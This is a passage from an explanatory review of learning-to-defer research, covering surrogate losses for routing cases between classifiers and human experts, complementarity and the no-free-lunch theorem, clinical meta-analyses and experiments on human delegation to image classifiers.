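The researchers tested the method on two sets of real records with simulated decision-makers. In one set, the task was to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. A separate neural network played the human and was also told whether the defendant had reoffended violently, which the classifier was not. In one version, the researchers flipped 30% of the simulated human's answers about defendants of below-average age, which left it less accurate overall than the classifier. The system that learned to defer handed over more of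 the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. It was more accurate than rejection learning at every rate of deferral, and the best versions were more accurate than either the classifier or the simulated human alone. This shows that the method can find a large weakness planted by the researchers, but real people's weaknesses may be harder to find.

### Comparing two separate estimates

Raghu and colleagues left the diabetic retinopathy classifier unchanged and trained two small extra networks. One predicted whether the doctors would disagree about a photograph, as a stand-in for human error, and the other predicted whether the classifier would disagree with the doctors. They subtracted the second prediction from the first and gave the machine the photographs with the largest differences, where its predicted advantage was greatest.

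They compared this with a simpler score based only on the classifier's own uncertainty, which amounts to a confidence threshold. Using that score, they found a set of 35% of the photographs on which the classifier made no errors. Using the difference between the two predictions, they found an error-free set of 44%, so estimating the human's errors as well as the machine's helped. The doctors and classifier together did considerably better still when the researchers ranked photographs by the true difference in error rates, which no router could know in advance. The researchers estimated that the doctors had the lower chance of error on only about 5% of the photographs.

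This approach is easy to build because each part is an ordinary prediction problem. It also gives the best possible rule if both estimates are accurate enough. Its weakness is that the classifier learns without information about which cases the human will take.

### Treating "hand over" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag found a way to train the classifier and the router together as an ordinary neural network with one extra output. A network that chooses among *K* answers normally has *K* outputs, which a function called softmax converts into positive numbers that add up to 1. The extra output, written ⊥, means "hand over". The system takes whichever action has the largest output.

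They couldn't train the network on the team's error rate directly. An error count stays flat and then jumps, so it provides no gradient, and minimising it is computationally hard. The usual solution is a surrogate loss, a smoother function that is easier to minimise. If *p*(*y*) is the softmax output for the correct answer and *p*(⊥) is the output for handing over, their surrogate loss for one training case is

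−log *p*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *p*(⊥).

The first term is the standard loss for training classifiers, and it falls as the network puts more weight on the correct answer. The second term applies only if the human was right on that case, and it falls as the network puts more weight on handing the case over. If the human was wrong, the network learns only to give the correct answer.

To see why minimising this gives the right rule, consider many cases with the same features *x*. Answer *y* is correct in a share *η*ᵧ(*x*) of them, and the human is right in a share *q*(*x*). The average loss is

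−Σᵧ *η*ᵧ(*x*) · log *p*(*y*) − *q*(*x*) · log *p*(⊥).

The outputs must add up to 1, and a sum of this form is smallest when each output is proportional to the weight in front of its logarithm. The *η*ᵧ(*x*) add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + *q*(*x*), and the best outputs are

*p*(*y*) = *η*ᵧ(*x*) / (1 + *q*(*x*)) and *p*(⊥) = *q*(*x*) / (1 + *q*(*x*)).

Since every output has the same denominator, *p*(⊥) is the largest exactly when *q*(*x*) is greater than every *η*ᵧ(*x*), which is the comparative rule.

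For a photograph of kind B, the weights are 0.80 for the more likely answer, 0.20 for the other and 0.88 for handing over. Dividing by their sum, 1.88, gives outputs of about 0.43, 0.11 and 0.47, so the system hands the case over. For kind C, the weights of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.50 become about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, so the network answers the case.

A surrogate loss with this property is called consistent. The guarantee assumes a model flexible enough to represent any function, trained on unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag showed that a multiclass version of Madras and colleagues' loss isn't consistent. When they tried that version on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the network learned never to defer. The network's loss on the training images fell to zero while the human's stayed constant, so the machine always looked like the better choice.

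The extra output is good for choosing who should answer, but Verma and Nalisnick, in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that it gives an uncalibrated estimate of the human's accuracy, which may not even be a valid probability. Solving the formula for *q* gives *p*(⊥) / (1 − *p*(⊥)), so if an imperfectly trained network outputs 0.6 for handing over, the human would have to be right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick replaced the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each option, including one for whether the human will be right. A clinic needs a calibrated estimate of its doctors' accuracy if it wants to show them why they received a case or to subtract the cost of their time.

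### When separate training fails

Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which training the classifier before the router goes wrong. The data contain a majority group and a minority group. The human classifies the majority perfectly, partly by using information the machine doesn't have. A straight line can separate the two classes well within the minority group, but not within the majority. The classifier and the router are each limited to one straight line.

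If the classifier is trained before the router, it learns to reduce its average error over everyone. The majority dominates that average, so the classifier's decision boundary suits neither group. The router can then send the majority to the human, but the classifier is already fixed, so its answers for the minority don't improve. If the two are trained together, the classifier can fit only the minority while the router learns to separate the two groups.

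Suppose the majority is 60% of cases, the compromise line is right on 70% of the minority, and the specialised line is right on 95%. If the human handles the majority and gets every case right, the team gets 88% right after separate training and 98% after joint training. The jointly trained classifier would do much worse if it had to handle every case alone.

In 200 simulated versions of this set-up, a variant of the extra-class loss beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1). The variant omits the first term of the loss on cases the human got right, so the classifier isn't trained to answer them. The original loss only matched separate training here, because a linear model couldn't fit every answer and also specialise.

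A more flexible model could perform worse because of that omission. The human is right on 90% of kind A cases, so only the remaining 10% would train the network to predict the answer. If her mistakes are equally common whichever answer is correct, the weight on the more likely answer is 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, while the weight on handing over is 0.90. The system would hand kind A to the human, although the machine is right 98% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag therefore recommend tuning how much weight to give the cases the human gets right.

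Joint training also did better when data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated human who was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest, joint training on 2,000 images reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. In another test, the simulated human was a typical person, whose answers were sampled from real people's labels of the same images. A version of joint training reached 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for separate training and 95.2% for the simulated person alone. It did so by handing over about 48% of the images, compared with about 21% for separate training, so it required more than twice as much human work.

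Combining a human and a machine can also change who is affected by the errors. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier for hateful and offensive tweets that wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than others, with a gap of 0.226 in false-positive rates. The simulated human had a gap of only 0.03, but adding this human through separately trained confidence estimates raised the gap to 0.449. Mozannar and Sontag's method didn't reduce the disparity significantly. The team's loss counts errors regardless of whom they affect, so a designer who cares about the disparity has to add a constraint. Madras and colleagues added a penalty for unequal error rates, and their system learned to defer at different rates for two groups to compensate for a biased simulated decision-maker.

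Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, analysed how much accuracy separate training can lose. They measured a model class's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. For yes-or-no tasks and well-chosen model classes, the worst-case extra error from separate training is at least 1/(*d*ₕ + 1) and at most *d*ᵣ/*d*ₕ, where *d*ₕ is the classifier's VC dimension and *d*ᵣ is the router's. With a classifier of dimension 10,000 and a router of dimension 100, the extra error for such classes is at most one percentage point. Both bounds fall as *d*ₕ grows, because a larger classifier has more capacity to learn the cases that the human will take as well as its own.

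Separate training also helps when the human has answered only some of the cases, because the classifier can learn from every case with a known correct answer and only the router needs the human's answers. Charusaie and colleagues showed that separate training can give better guarantees than joint training in this setting if the model class contains the best possible classifier.

### Why small models are hard to train

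Small models have the most to gain from joint training, but they are also hard to train well. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied yes-or-no tasks in which the classifier and the router are both linear, meaning that each divides the cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They proved that even when some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, the rate for coin tossing, unless NP = RP. That would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which computer scientists generally believe is false. When there is no human to defer to, an efficient algorithm can find a perfect linear classifier if one exists.

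The proof uses a problem already known to be hard. The task is to find two lines from examples, where the correct answer is "yes" only for points on the right side of both lines. Suppose the human always answers "no". If the classifier uses one line and the router sends the human every point on the wrong side of the other, the human is correct on those points and the classifier is correct on the rest. An efficient method for finding good classifier–router pairs would therefore also solve the two-line problem.

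Moderately sized problems may still be solvable even though the task is hard in the worst case. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which good commercial software exists. For each training case, one yes-or-no variable records whether the machine gets it wrong, and another records whether the router hands it to the human. The software searches for the two lines that give the fewest team errors on the training data, and a designer can add limits, such as a maximum share of cases for the human. The method becomes too slow for large datasets.

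For those, the researchers proposed another surrogate loss:

−2 log[ *p*(*y*) + 1{*m* = *y*} · *p*(⊥) ].

If the human was right, the network can reduce this loss by giving the correct answer or by handing over, and it doesn't need to do both. Suppose it puts 0.90 on handing over and 0.05 on the correct answer. The new loss is about 0.1, while the 2020 loss is about 3.1, mostly because it penalizes the low probability on the correct answer even though the network hands the case over.

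If a perfect pair exists, such a pair minimizes the new loss, for linear models as well as many neural networks. But the loss isn't convex, so training can in principle get stuck in a poor solution. On simulated data with 1,000 training cases, where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, the exact program reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8%, and the best earlier method, the 2020 loss, 21.4%. On real datasets, including chest X-rays and hate speech, the differences were much smaller, and the new loss was about as good as the best existing method on each task. The classifier may be very poor on the cases it hands over, which is a problem if the human is unavailable.

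### Adding a router to a finished model

Joint training only works if the designer can retrain the classifier. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, or a company that uses a language model through an online service, usually can't. Post-hoc learning to defer instead keeps the model fixed and trains only the router. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) take this approach.

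The best rule for a fixed model is nearly the same as before. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* gives a rule that hands a case to the expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a threshold *c*. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the router compares the expert's chance of being right with P(*h*(*x*) = *Y* | *X* = *x*), the chance that this model's answer is right. The model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to that chance, but the router can learn to correct it.

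Many earlier methods also fix during training the share of cases that the human receives. Ponomarev (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions*, instead trains a model to rank cases by the expected benefit of handing them over, so an operator can change the share without retraining. In the clinic example, the benefit is +0.08 for B, −0.05 for C, −0.08 for A and −0.30 for D. If the doctor has time for only 10% of the photographs, she should get half of B, and the team scores 85.8%. If a regulator requires her to see 30%, she should get all of B and half of C, and the team scores 86.1%. Ranking by the network's confidence would send her C first, even though handing over C lowers the team's accuracy.

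Most of these methods learn from a fixed set of past cases, but *To Defer or Not to Defer?* addresses a system that learns while it runs. Human feedback arrives late, and only for the questions the system hands over. A system that never hands over a certain kind of question therefore gets no feedback on whether its experts could have answered it.

The "expert" can also be another machine. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, describes a lightweight router that decides whether a small language model should answer a question or pass it to a larger one. He is also investigating routers that make this choice for each token, or short piece of text, that a language model produces. He lists several remaining weaknesses of learning to defer, including that it can be unreliable when the cases change and that attackers can manipulate inputs to send them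 to a weaker decision-maker or to overload the human experts. He also notes that surrogate losses with a consistency guarantee can lead to poor solutions when the model class is limited.

### Several experts

A clinic with more than one doctor has to choose which of them should see a photograph. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give each expert an extra class of their own and a cost, for example

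*c*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) = *α*ⱼ · 1{expert *j* is wrong} + *β*ⱼ,

where *α*ⱼ is the cost of that expert's mistakes and *β*ⱼ is the fee for asking. The best choice is the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a senior doctor is right on 88% of the photographs of kind B and costs 0.05 a look, while a junior doctor is right on 85% and costs 0.01. With errors costing 1, the expected costs are 0.17 for the senior doctor, 0.16 for the junior and 0.20 for the network, so the junior doctor should get the photograph.

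The surrogate loss becomes

ℓ(*y*) + Σⱼ (1 − *c*ⱼ) · ℓ(⊥ⱼ),

where ℓ is an ordinary classification loss and ⊥ⱼ is the class for handing over to expert *j*. With one expert, the logarithmic loss and no fee, this is the 2020 loss again. Mao and colleagues proved guarantees that apply to the particular set of models in use, whereas ordinary consistency assumes that the model could be any function. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extended both the extra-class loss and Verma and Nalisnick's separate classifiers to several experts, and studied how well each version estimates the probability that a given expert will be right.

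Some cases need more than one person. Montreuil gives the example of cancer treatment, where radiologists, pathologists and oncologists contribute different expertise. He has developed routers that send a case to the best *k* experts together. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a system in which the human makes every decision, and the learned policy chooses which information to show her instead of choosing who decides.

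### When the router is unsure

A router can easily be wrong about who is more accurate. If the clinic estimates accuracy on kind B from 50 photographs for the doctor and another 50 for the network, the standard errors are about 5 and 6 percentage points. The doctor's true advantage of 8 points would then appear as a disadvantage roughly one time in seven.

Several researchers have handled uncertainty with conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answer with a set of plausible answers. The designer reserves some cases with known answers and measures how poorly the model's scores fit those answers. These measurements determine a cut-off, and for each new case the set contains every answer that passes it. With a target of 90%, the sets contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new cases resemble the reserved ones.

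*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) applies this to the classifier without training a router. If the set for a case contains only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it hands the case to the expert whose past pattern of mistakes best suits it. Adding or removing an expert is easy because it requires only that person's record of past answers. But the decision to hand over depends only on the machine's uncertainty, as with Chow's rule. In the clinic example, the network's sets for kind C would mostly contain both "yes" and "no", so the photographs would go to a doctor who does worse on them than the network.

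Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply the method to the router instead. The router can output "machine", "human" or both, and it outputs both when it can't determine which is more likely to be right. The system can then abstain, or ask both and accept the answer only if they agree. Their earlier workshop version tested abstention and consensus on CIFAR-10 and reported improvements over the ordinary router. The 2026 paper found that using the router's uncertainty led to safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech. Asking both takes more human time, so the clinic would have to weigh that time against the $40 that a look at a photograph of kind B is worth.

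## When dividing the cases beats the better party alone

In the clinic example, sending the photographs of kind B to the doctor raised accuracy from the network's 85.0% to 86.6%. Another clinic whose doctor and network had the same average accuracies as these could gain far more from routing, or nothing. The possible gain depends on how often each is right when the other is wrong.

### What counts as complementarity

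Complementarity means that a human and a machine together do better than the better of the two would do alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state it in terms of loss, or average error. A team achieves complementarity on a set of cases if

*L*(team) < min{*L*(human), *L*(machine)}.

A weaker result is augmentation, in which the team does better than the human alone. Suppose the doctor is right on 80% of photographs, the network on 85%, and the doctor with the network's advice on 83%. The advice helps her, but the clinic would make fewer errors if the network graded every photograph alone. An experiment that only compares doctors with and without advice wouldn't show this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) therefore measured both results in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, calling complementarity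 "synergy".

Ferrario and colleagues point out that the definition of complementarity leaves a lot out. A team that is right on 40% of cases meets it if its members are right on only 30% and 35% alone. A gain of a tenth of a percentage point counts the same as a gain of ten points, even if the smaller gain takes twice as much of the doctor's time. Because the losses depend on the correct answers, nobody can tell while deciding a case whether the team is achieving complementarity.

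### The most a router can gain

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 photographs with known answers, and the doctor and the network have each graded all of them.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 680 | 120 |
| Doctor wrong | 170 | 30 |

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of cases that only the human gets right the opportunity, Ω, and the share that only the machine gets right the risk, *R*. Here Ω is 12% and *R* is 17%. A perfect router would choose a correct party whenever at least one is right, so it would get 970 photographs right, compared with 850 for the network, a gain of 12 percentage points.

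The same calculation works for any table. Let *b* be the share of cases on which both are right. The human's accuracy is *b* + Ω, the machine's is *b* + *R*, and the perfect router's is *b* + Ω + *R*. The router's gain over the better party is therefore

(*b* + Ω + *R*) − (*b* + max{Ω, *R*}) = min{Ω, *R*}.

If the network were wrong on only 2% of photographs, no doctor, however skilled, could help a router gain more than 2 points.

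A real router hands the doctor some photographs that it should have left with the network. The team's accuracy is the network's accuracy, plus the share of all cases that the router hands over and only the doctor gets right, minus the share that it hands over and only the network gets right. If the router hands over 200 of the 1,000 photographs, including 60 that only the doctor gets right and 20 that only the network gets right, the team scores 85% + 6% − 2% = 89%. If it picks the 200 at random, they will include, on average, 24 that only the doctor gets right and 34 that only the network gets right, and the team will score 84%.

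The gap between a perfect router and a good one can be large. In the earlier example with four kinds of photograph, suppose the doctor's and the network's mistakes are independent within each kind. The opportunity is then about 9.5%, but the comparative rule gains only 1.6 points. Almost half of the opportunity lies in kind C, where the doctor is right half the time and the network 55% of the time. The doctor could correct many of the network's errors there, but nothing in the photograph indicates which ones.

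Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses as its benchmark a perfect router, which adopts the better of the two answers in every case, instead of the better party. No real router can beat it, because a router always adopts one of the two answers. A system that blends the answers sometimes can. If a doctor estimates a patient's blood pressure at 118, a machine estimates it at 126 and the true value is 122, the average is exactly right. Yes-or-no answers have nothing in between, so the perfect router is the most that any division of the cases can achieve.

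### Why shared mistakes shrink the gain

In a second clinic, the doctor and the network are again 80% and 85% accurate, but they tend to get the same photographs wrong.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 770 | 30 |
| Doctor wrong | 80 | 120 |

The opportunity is now 3%, so a perfect router could gain only 3 points instead of 12. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap by the excess joint error,

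*C* = P(both wrong) − P(human wrong) · P(machine wrong),

which is the covariance between the two parties' errors. It is 0.03 − 0.20 × 0.15 = 0 at the first clinic and 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09 at the second. With the accuracies fixed, each extra point of *C* takes one point off the opportunity and one off the risk, so it also takes one point off the most that a router can gain. If the errors were negatively correlated, the gain could be larger than 12 points. On a set of tasks in which people and AI models judged AI behaviour and factual claims, Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5%.

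People and machines often make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this overlap as the fraction of the machine's information that the human already has. In the model, a person who treats the machine's recommendation as independent evidence counts the shared information twice. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak machine makes her decisions worse than no advice would. A router avoids the double counting because only one party answers each case, but shared information still reduces the possible gain from routing.

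Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a forecaster who knows how noisy her own forecasts are but is unsure how good the machine's are. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and she knows that the machine's forecasts have at least some minimum covariance *δ* with the truth, she can always improve her forecasts by giving the machine's some weight. If the covariance of the errors could be as high as a positive number *γ*, she can be sure of improving only if

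*γ* < *δ* · (share of the variance in her forecasts that is noise).

With *δ* = 0.5 and 40% noise, *γ* has to be below 0.2. An expert whose forecasts are 10% noise needs *γ* below 0.05. On real forecasting and social-science questions, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Prompting the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Their benchmark was the human alone, so a forecaster who met the condition on *γ* might still do worse than the machine.

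### The no-free-lunch theorem

Routing each case to the more confident party can fail even when both parties' confidence is calibrated. Suppose a doctor and a network each give a calibrated probability that a patient needs a specialist, and the clinic goes with whichever is further from 50%. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this rule can do worse than both the doctor and the network.

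Peng and colleagues proved a theorem about yes-or-no questions, with accuracy measured as the share of answers that are right. It assumes that every party is perfectly calibrated and that a strategy is a fixed rule that uses only the parties' probabilities to answer "yes" or "no", without randomness. They call a strategy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party on every possible set of cases. A reliable strategy must always follow the same party, except where another party reports exactly 0% or 100%. (When the party it follows reports exactly 50%, it can give either answer, as long as it always gives the same one.) Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and going with the more confident party are therefore not reliable.

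The following example, with invented numbers, uses their method of construction. The clinic has 32 photographs.

| Photographs | Needs a specialist? | Doctor's probability | Network's probability | More confident party's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 75% | 20% | No |
| 1 | No | 75% | 0% | No |
| 12 | No | 0% | 20% | No |
| 3 | Yes | 20% | 75% | No |
| 1 | No | 0% | 75% | No |
| 12 | No | 20% | 0% | No |

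Both parties are perfectly calibrated. The doctor gives a probability of 75% to four patients, three of whom need a specialist, and 20% to 15 patients, three of whom need one. None of the 13 patients to whom she gives 0% needs one. All these counts are the same for the network. Each party alone gets 28 of the 32 patients right, or 87.5%. Going with the more confident party for each patient gets 26 right, or 81.25%, and misses every patient who needs a specialist.

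However, calibration is an average over all the cases to which a party gives the same probability. The network gives 15 patients a 20% chance of needing a specialist, which is correct for the group, but the three to whom the doctor gives 75% all need one. A patient's chance of needing a specialist therefore depends on the doctor's estimate as well as the network's, and the network's calibration record can't show this.

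The theorem is about the worst case, so going with the more confident party may still work well at a particular clinic. But the clinic can't be sure of that from calibration alone. Peng and colleagues also note that the result doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two answers, and that it depends on the measure of success. Averaging the probabilities is reliable if the clinic scores them by squared error instead of counting wrong answers.

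### How the deferral rule escapes the theorem

If the estimates of both parties' chances are accurate, the comparative rule does at least as well as either party alone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule uses information that the theorem's strategies lack.

That information is the joint record of both parties' answers and the ground truth on the same past cases. At the clinic with 32 photographs, this record would show that whenever one party says 75% and the other says 20%, the party that says 75% is right, and that an answer of 0% is always right. A router that followed this pattern would get all 32 photographs right using the same probabilities that led the simpler rule to errors. Peng and colleagues cite learning to defer as a method that works because it has such joint data. The other way to get around the theorem is for the parties' judgments to be independent, as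 in Condorcet's jury theorem, where a majority vote of jurors who are each more often right than wrong beats any one of them. But nobody can guarantee that a doctor's and a network's judgments will be independent.

The learned rule's performance depends on how closely the clinic's current cases match its record. If another hospital used the rule without retraining it, the rule would again be a fixed function of two probabilities. The theorem implies that the rule would do worse than both the doctor and the network at some possible hospital.

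### When the person makes the final choice

Under human oversight, the person's own judgment does the routing. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when such a team achieves complementarity. They assume that when the two parties agree, the final answer is the one they agree on. The team then does better than both parties exactly when two conditions hold:

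- Human correction: when the final answer follows the human against the machine, the human is right more than half the time.
- Algorithmic correction: when the final answer follows the machine against the human, the machine is right more than half the time.

The team's answers differ from the machine's only where the human has overruled it, so the team beats the machine only if she is right in most of those disagreements. By the same argument, the team beats the human only if the machine is right in most of the disagreements where its answer stands. To beat both on yes-or-no questions, a router must meet the same conditions. The doctor has to be right in more than half of the disagreements it sends to her, and the network in more than half of the rest.

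Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven clinical studies, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a machine's answer and then made a final decision. The table shows accuracy in each study. The last column gives the accuracy of a perfect router, calculated from their reported counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Final decision | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
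| Knee MRI scans | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 94.6% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 79.9% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 95.1% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 92.9% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 89.7% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 94.6% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 87.0% |

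In the three studies of X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions, the final decisions beat both the clinicians and the machine. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and they failed to correct it. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They argue that a strong machine can lead people to rely on it too much and stop catching its errors.

The counts support the pattern better than they support that explanation. In the four studies without complementarity, clinicians who were right when the machine was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. In the colorectal study, where the team did succeed, they kept it only 64% of the time. The bigger problem in the four studies seems to have been that clinicians listened to the machine too little. When they were wrong and the machine was right, they changed their minds only 16% to 41% of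 the time, compared with 77% in the colorectal study and 81% in the X-ray study.

A stronger machine also makes human correction harder for a purely arithmetical reason. When the machine is more accurate, the human is wrong in most disagreements, so a clinician who overrules it has to choose those cases well just to match its accuracy. The seven studies can't show how much each cause matters, since they weren't designed to vary the machine's strength and five of them used simulated machines. In each study, a perfect router could have gained about 9 to 16 points over the better party, while the clinicians' own choices gained at most about 9.

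### What the pooled experiments tested

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the machine alone and the two together. The researchers compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the teams did better than the humans alone (*g* = 0.64), which is augmentation, but worse than the better party alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not achieve complementarity.

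The team beat both the human and the machine when the human was the more accurate of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the machine when the machine was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the machine was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the machine, while people detecting fake hotel reviews went from 55% alone to 69% with the machine, still worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The results also match the seven clinical studies, in which complementarity appeared only where the clinicians were at least slightly better than the machine.

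These results provide very little evidence about routing. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to the human and the machine in advance, and even these divided the work by subtask, not by case. They produced four results, with an average *g* of 0.22 and a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is consistent with a sizeable loss or a large gain. The meta-analysis also excluded simulations, so Mozannar and Sontag's tests with simulated experts would not have qualified. The meta-analysis is good evidence against assuming that a person who has seen a machine's advice will beat the machine, but it doesn't show whether a router would.

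In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis of generative AI by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for, read and extract data from 420 papers. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better party (*g* = −0.35). Experiments with some division of labour showed more synergy than those without, but the researchers call this comparison exploratory because the experiments may also have differed in other ways.

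People may also do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn, for example by not telling them whether their decisions were right. Experiments that gave this feedback showed somewhat more synergy, although few experiments have varied feedback directly. Feedback gives a person the same kind of record that a router learns from, containing her answer, the machine's answer and the correct answer.

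## Experiments on who delegates better, the person or the machine

A clinic that divides its photographs between an ophthalmologist and a neural network can let either one choose which cases to pass to the other. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested both arrangements with 100 pictures of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each picture had ten possible labels. Inception v3, an image classifier from 2016, labelled 77 of the pictures correctly.

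In August 2018 the researchers recruited 449 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned them at random to three groups:

- 149 people labelled all the images themselves.
- 154 people could press a button on any image to delegate it to the machine. They knew its overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned five cents for each correct label, whether it was theirs or the machine's.
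- 146 people also labelled all the images themselves, and the researchers later combined their answers with the machine's.

The combined answers simulate a classifier that can hand images over to a person. If the classifier's confidence in its most likely label for an image was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the person's answer counted. Otherwise, the classifier's did.

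| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the machine | 74.0% |
| Machine alone | 77.0% |
| Machine that could hand over to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect router | 89.9% |

People who could delegate were not significantly more accurate than people working alone. They would have scored 77%, above their actual average, by delegating all 100 images to the machine. When the machine decided what to delegate, its rule raised its score by 10 points, out of the 12.9 possible with perfect routing. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the machine alone. The exact threshold mattered little, since any value from 0.65 to 0.81 gave more than 84%.

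In the earlier clinic example, a threshold at the human's average accuracy made things worse because the photographs the network was unsure about were also hard for the doctor. Here, people could correctly label most of the images the machine got wrong, and the machine's scores were well calibrated on average, with a mean top score of 0.769.

### Why people delegated badly

Fügener and colleagues measured an image's difficulty by the share of people working alone who labelled it correctly, and compared this with how often people in the second group delegated it. On the 59 images that at least 70% of people working alone got right, the second group delegated harder images more often. According to the fitted line, they delegated an image about 5% of the time if 95% of people could label it, and 16% of the time if 75% could. On the 41 harder images, the relationship disappeared, and they delegated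 roughly 18% of the time whether 60% or 20% of people could label the image.

People in the first study might not have thought of a good strategy, might not have wanted to use the machine, or might not have known which images they would get wrong. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran a second study with 453 new people, who rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as before. The researchers advised another group to delegate unless their certainty was 4. The software applied that rule automatically for a third group.

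| Group | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Strategy explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Strategy enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the strategy had no significant effect on accuracy. Enforcing it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which was only just significant (*p* = 0.048). Neither group differed significantly from the machine working alone.

Fügener and colleagues blame poor metaknowledge, which is the ability to know which questions one can answer correctly. People's certainty tracked difficulty on the easier images but not on the harder ones. The researchers found little aversion to the machine, because people delegated the images they felt unsure about and delegated more than twice as many once they had heard the strategy. People followed a sensible rule but judged their own ability poorly.

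Their certainty was informative, however. When people in the group without advice kept an image, they were right 43% of the time at certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. If the machine had been 77% accurate on whatever it received, enforcing the rule should have gained more than 2.7 points. If the enforced group was right on 87% of the images it kept, the machine must have been right on only about 59% of the images it took over for overall accuracy to be 77.5%. The images people were unsure about would then often have been hard for the machine too. The strategy used only the person's certainty and did not compare it with the machine's chance of being right on the same image.

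Another possibility is that some people overstated their certainty. The enforced group reported higher certainty than the others, and the researchers suggest that people may have done this to stop the machine from taking their images. If so, they were somewhat reluctant to give up control, even though people willingly delegated when the choice was theirs.

In 2021 the researchers tested whether feedback would help people delegate better. After each image, 141 people saw their own answer, the machine's answer and the correct one, while 148 others got no feedback. Accuracy was 54.4% with feedback and 53.4% without it, and both groups delegated about 12% of the images. This is weak evidence that feedback can't teach metaknowledge, because accuracy was far below the 2018 level. The researchers attribute the drop to careless work by online participants during the pandemic.

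Another 2021 study blurred the images, which cut the machine's accuracy to 54%. People working alone got 48.1%. If the machine had handed people the images on which its top score was below 0.50, their combined accuracy would have been about 63%, so its scores were still useful on images of lower quality than its training images. The researchers found that threshold by trying many on the same data, but every threshold below 0.95 gave higher accuracy than either the machine or people alone.

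### What the experiment can say about trust

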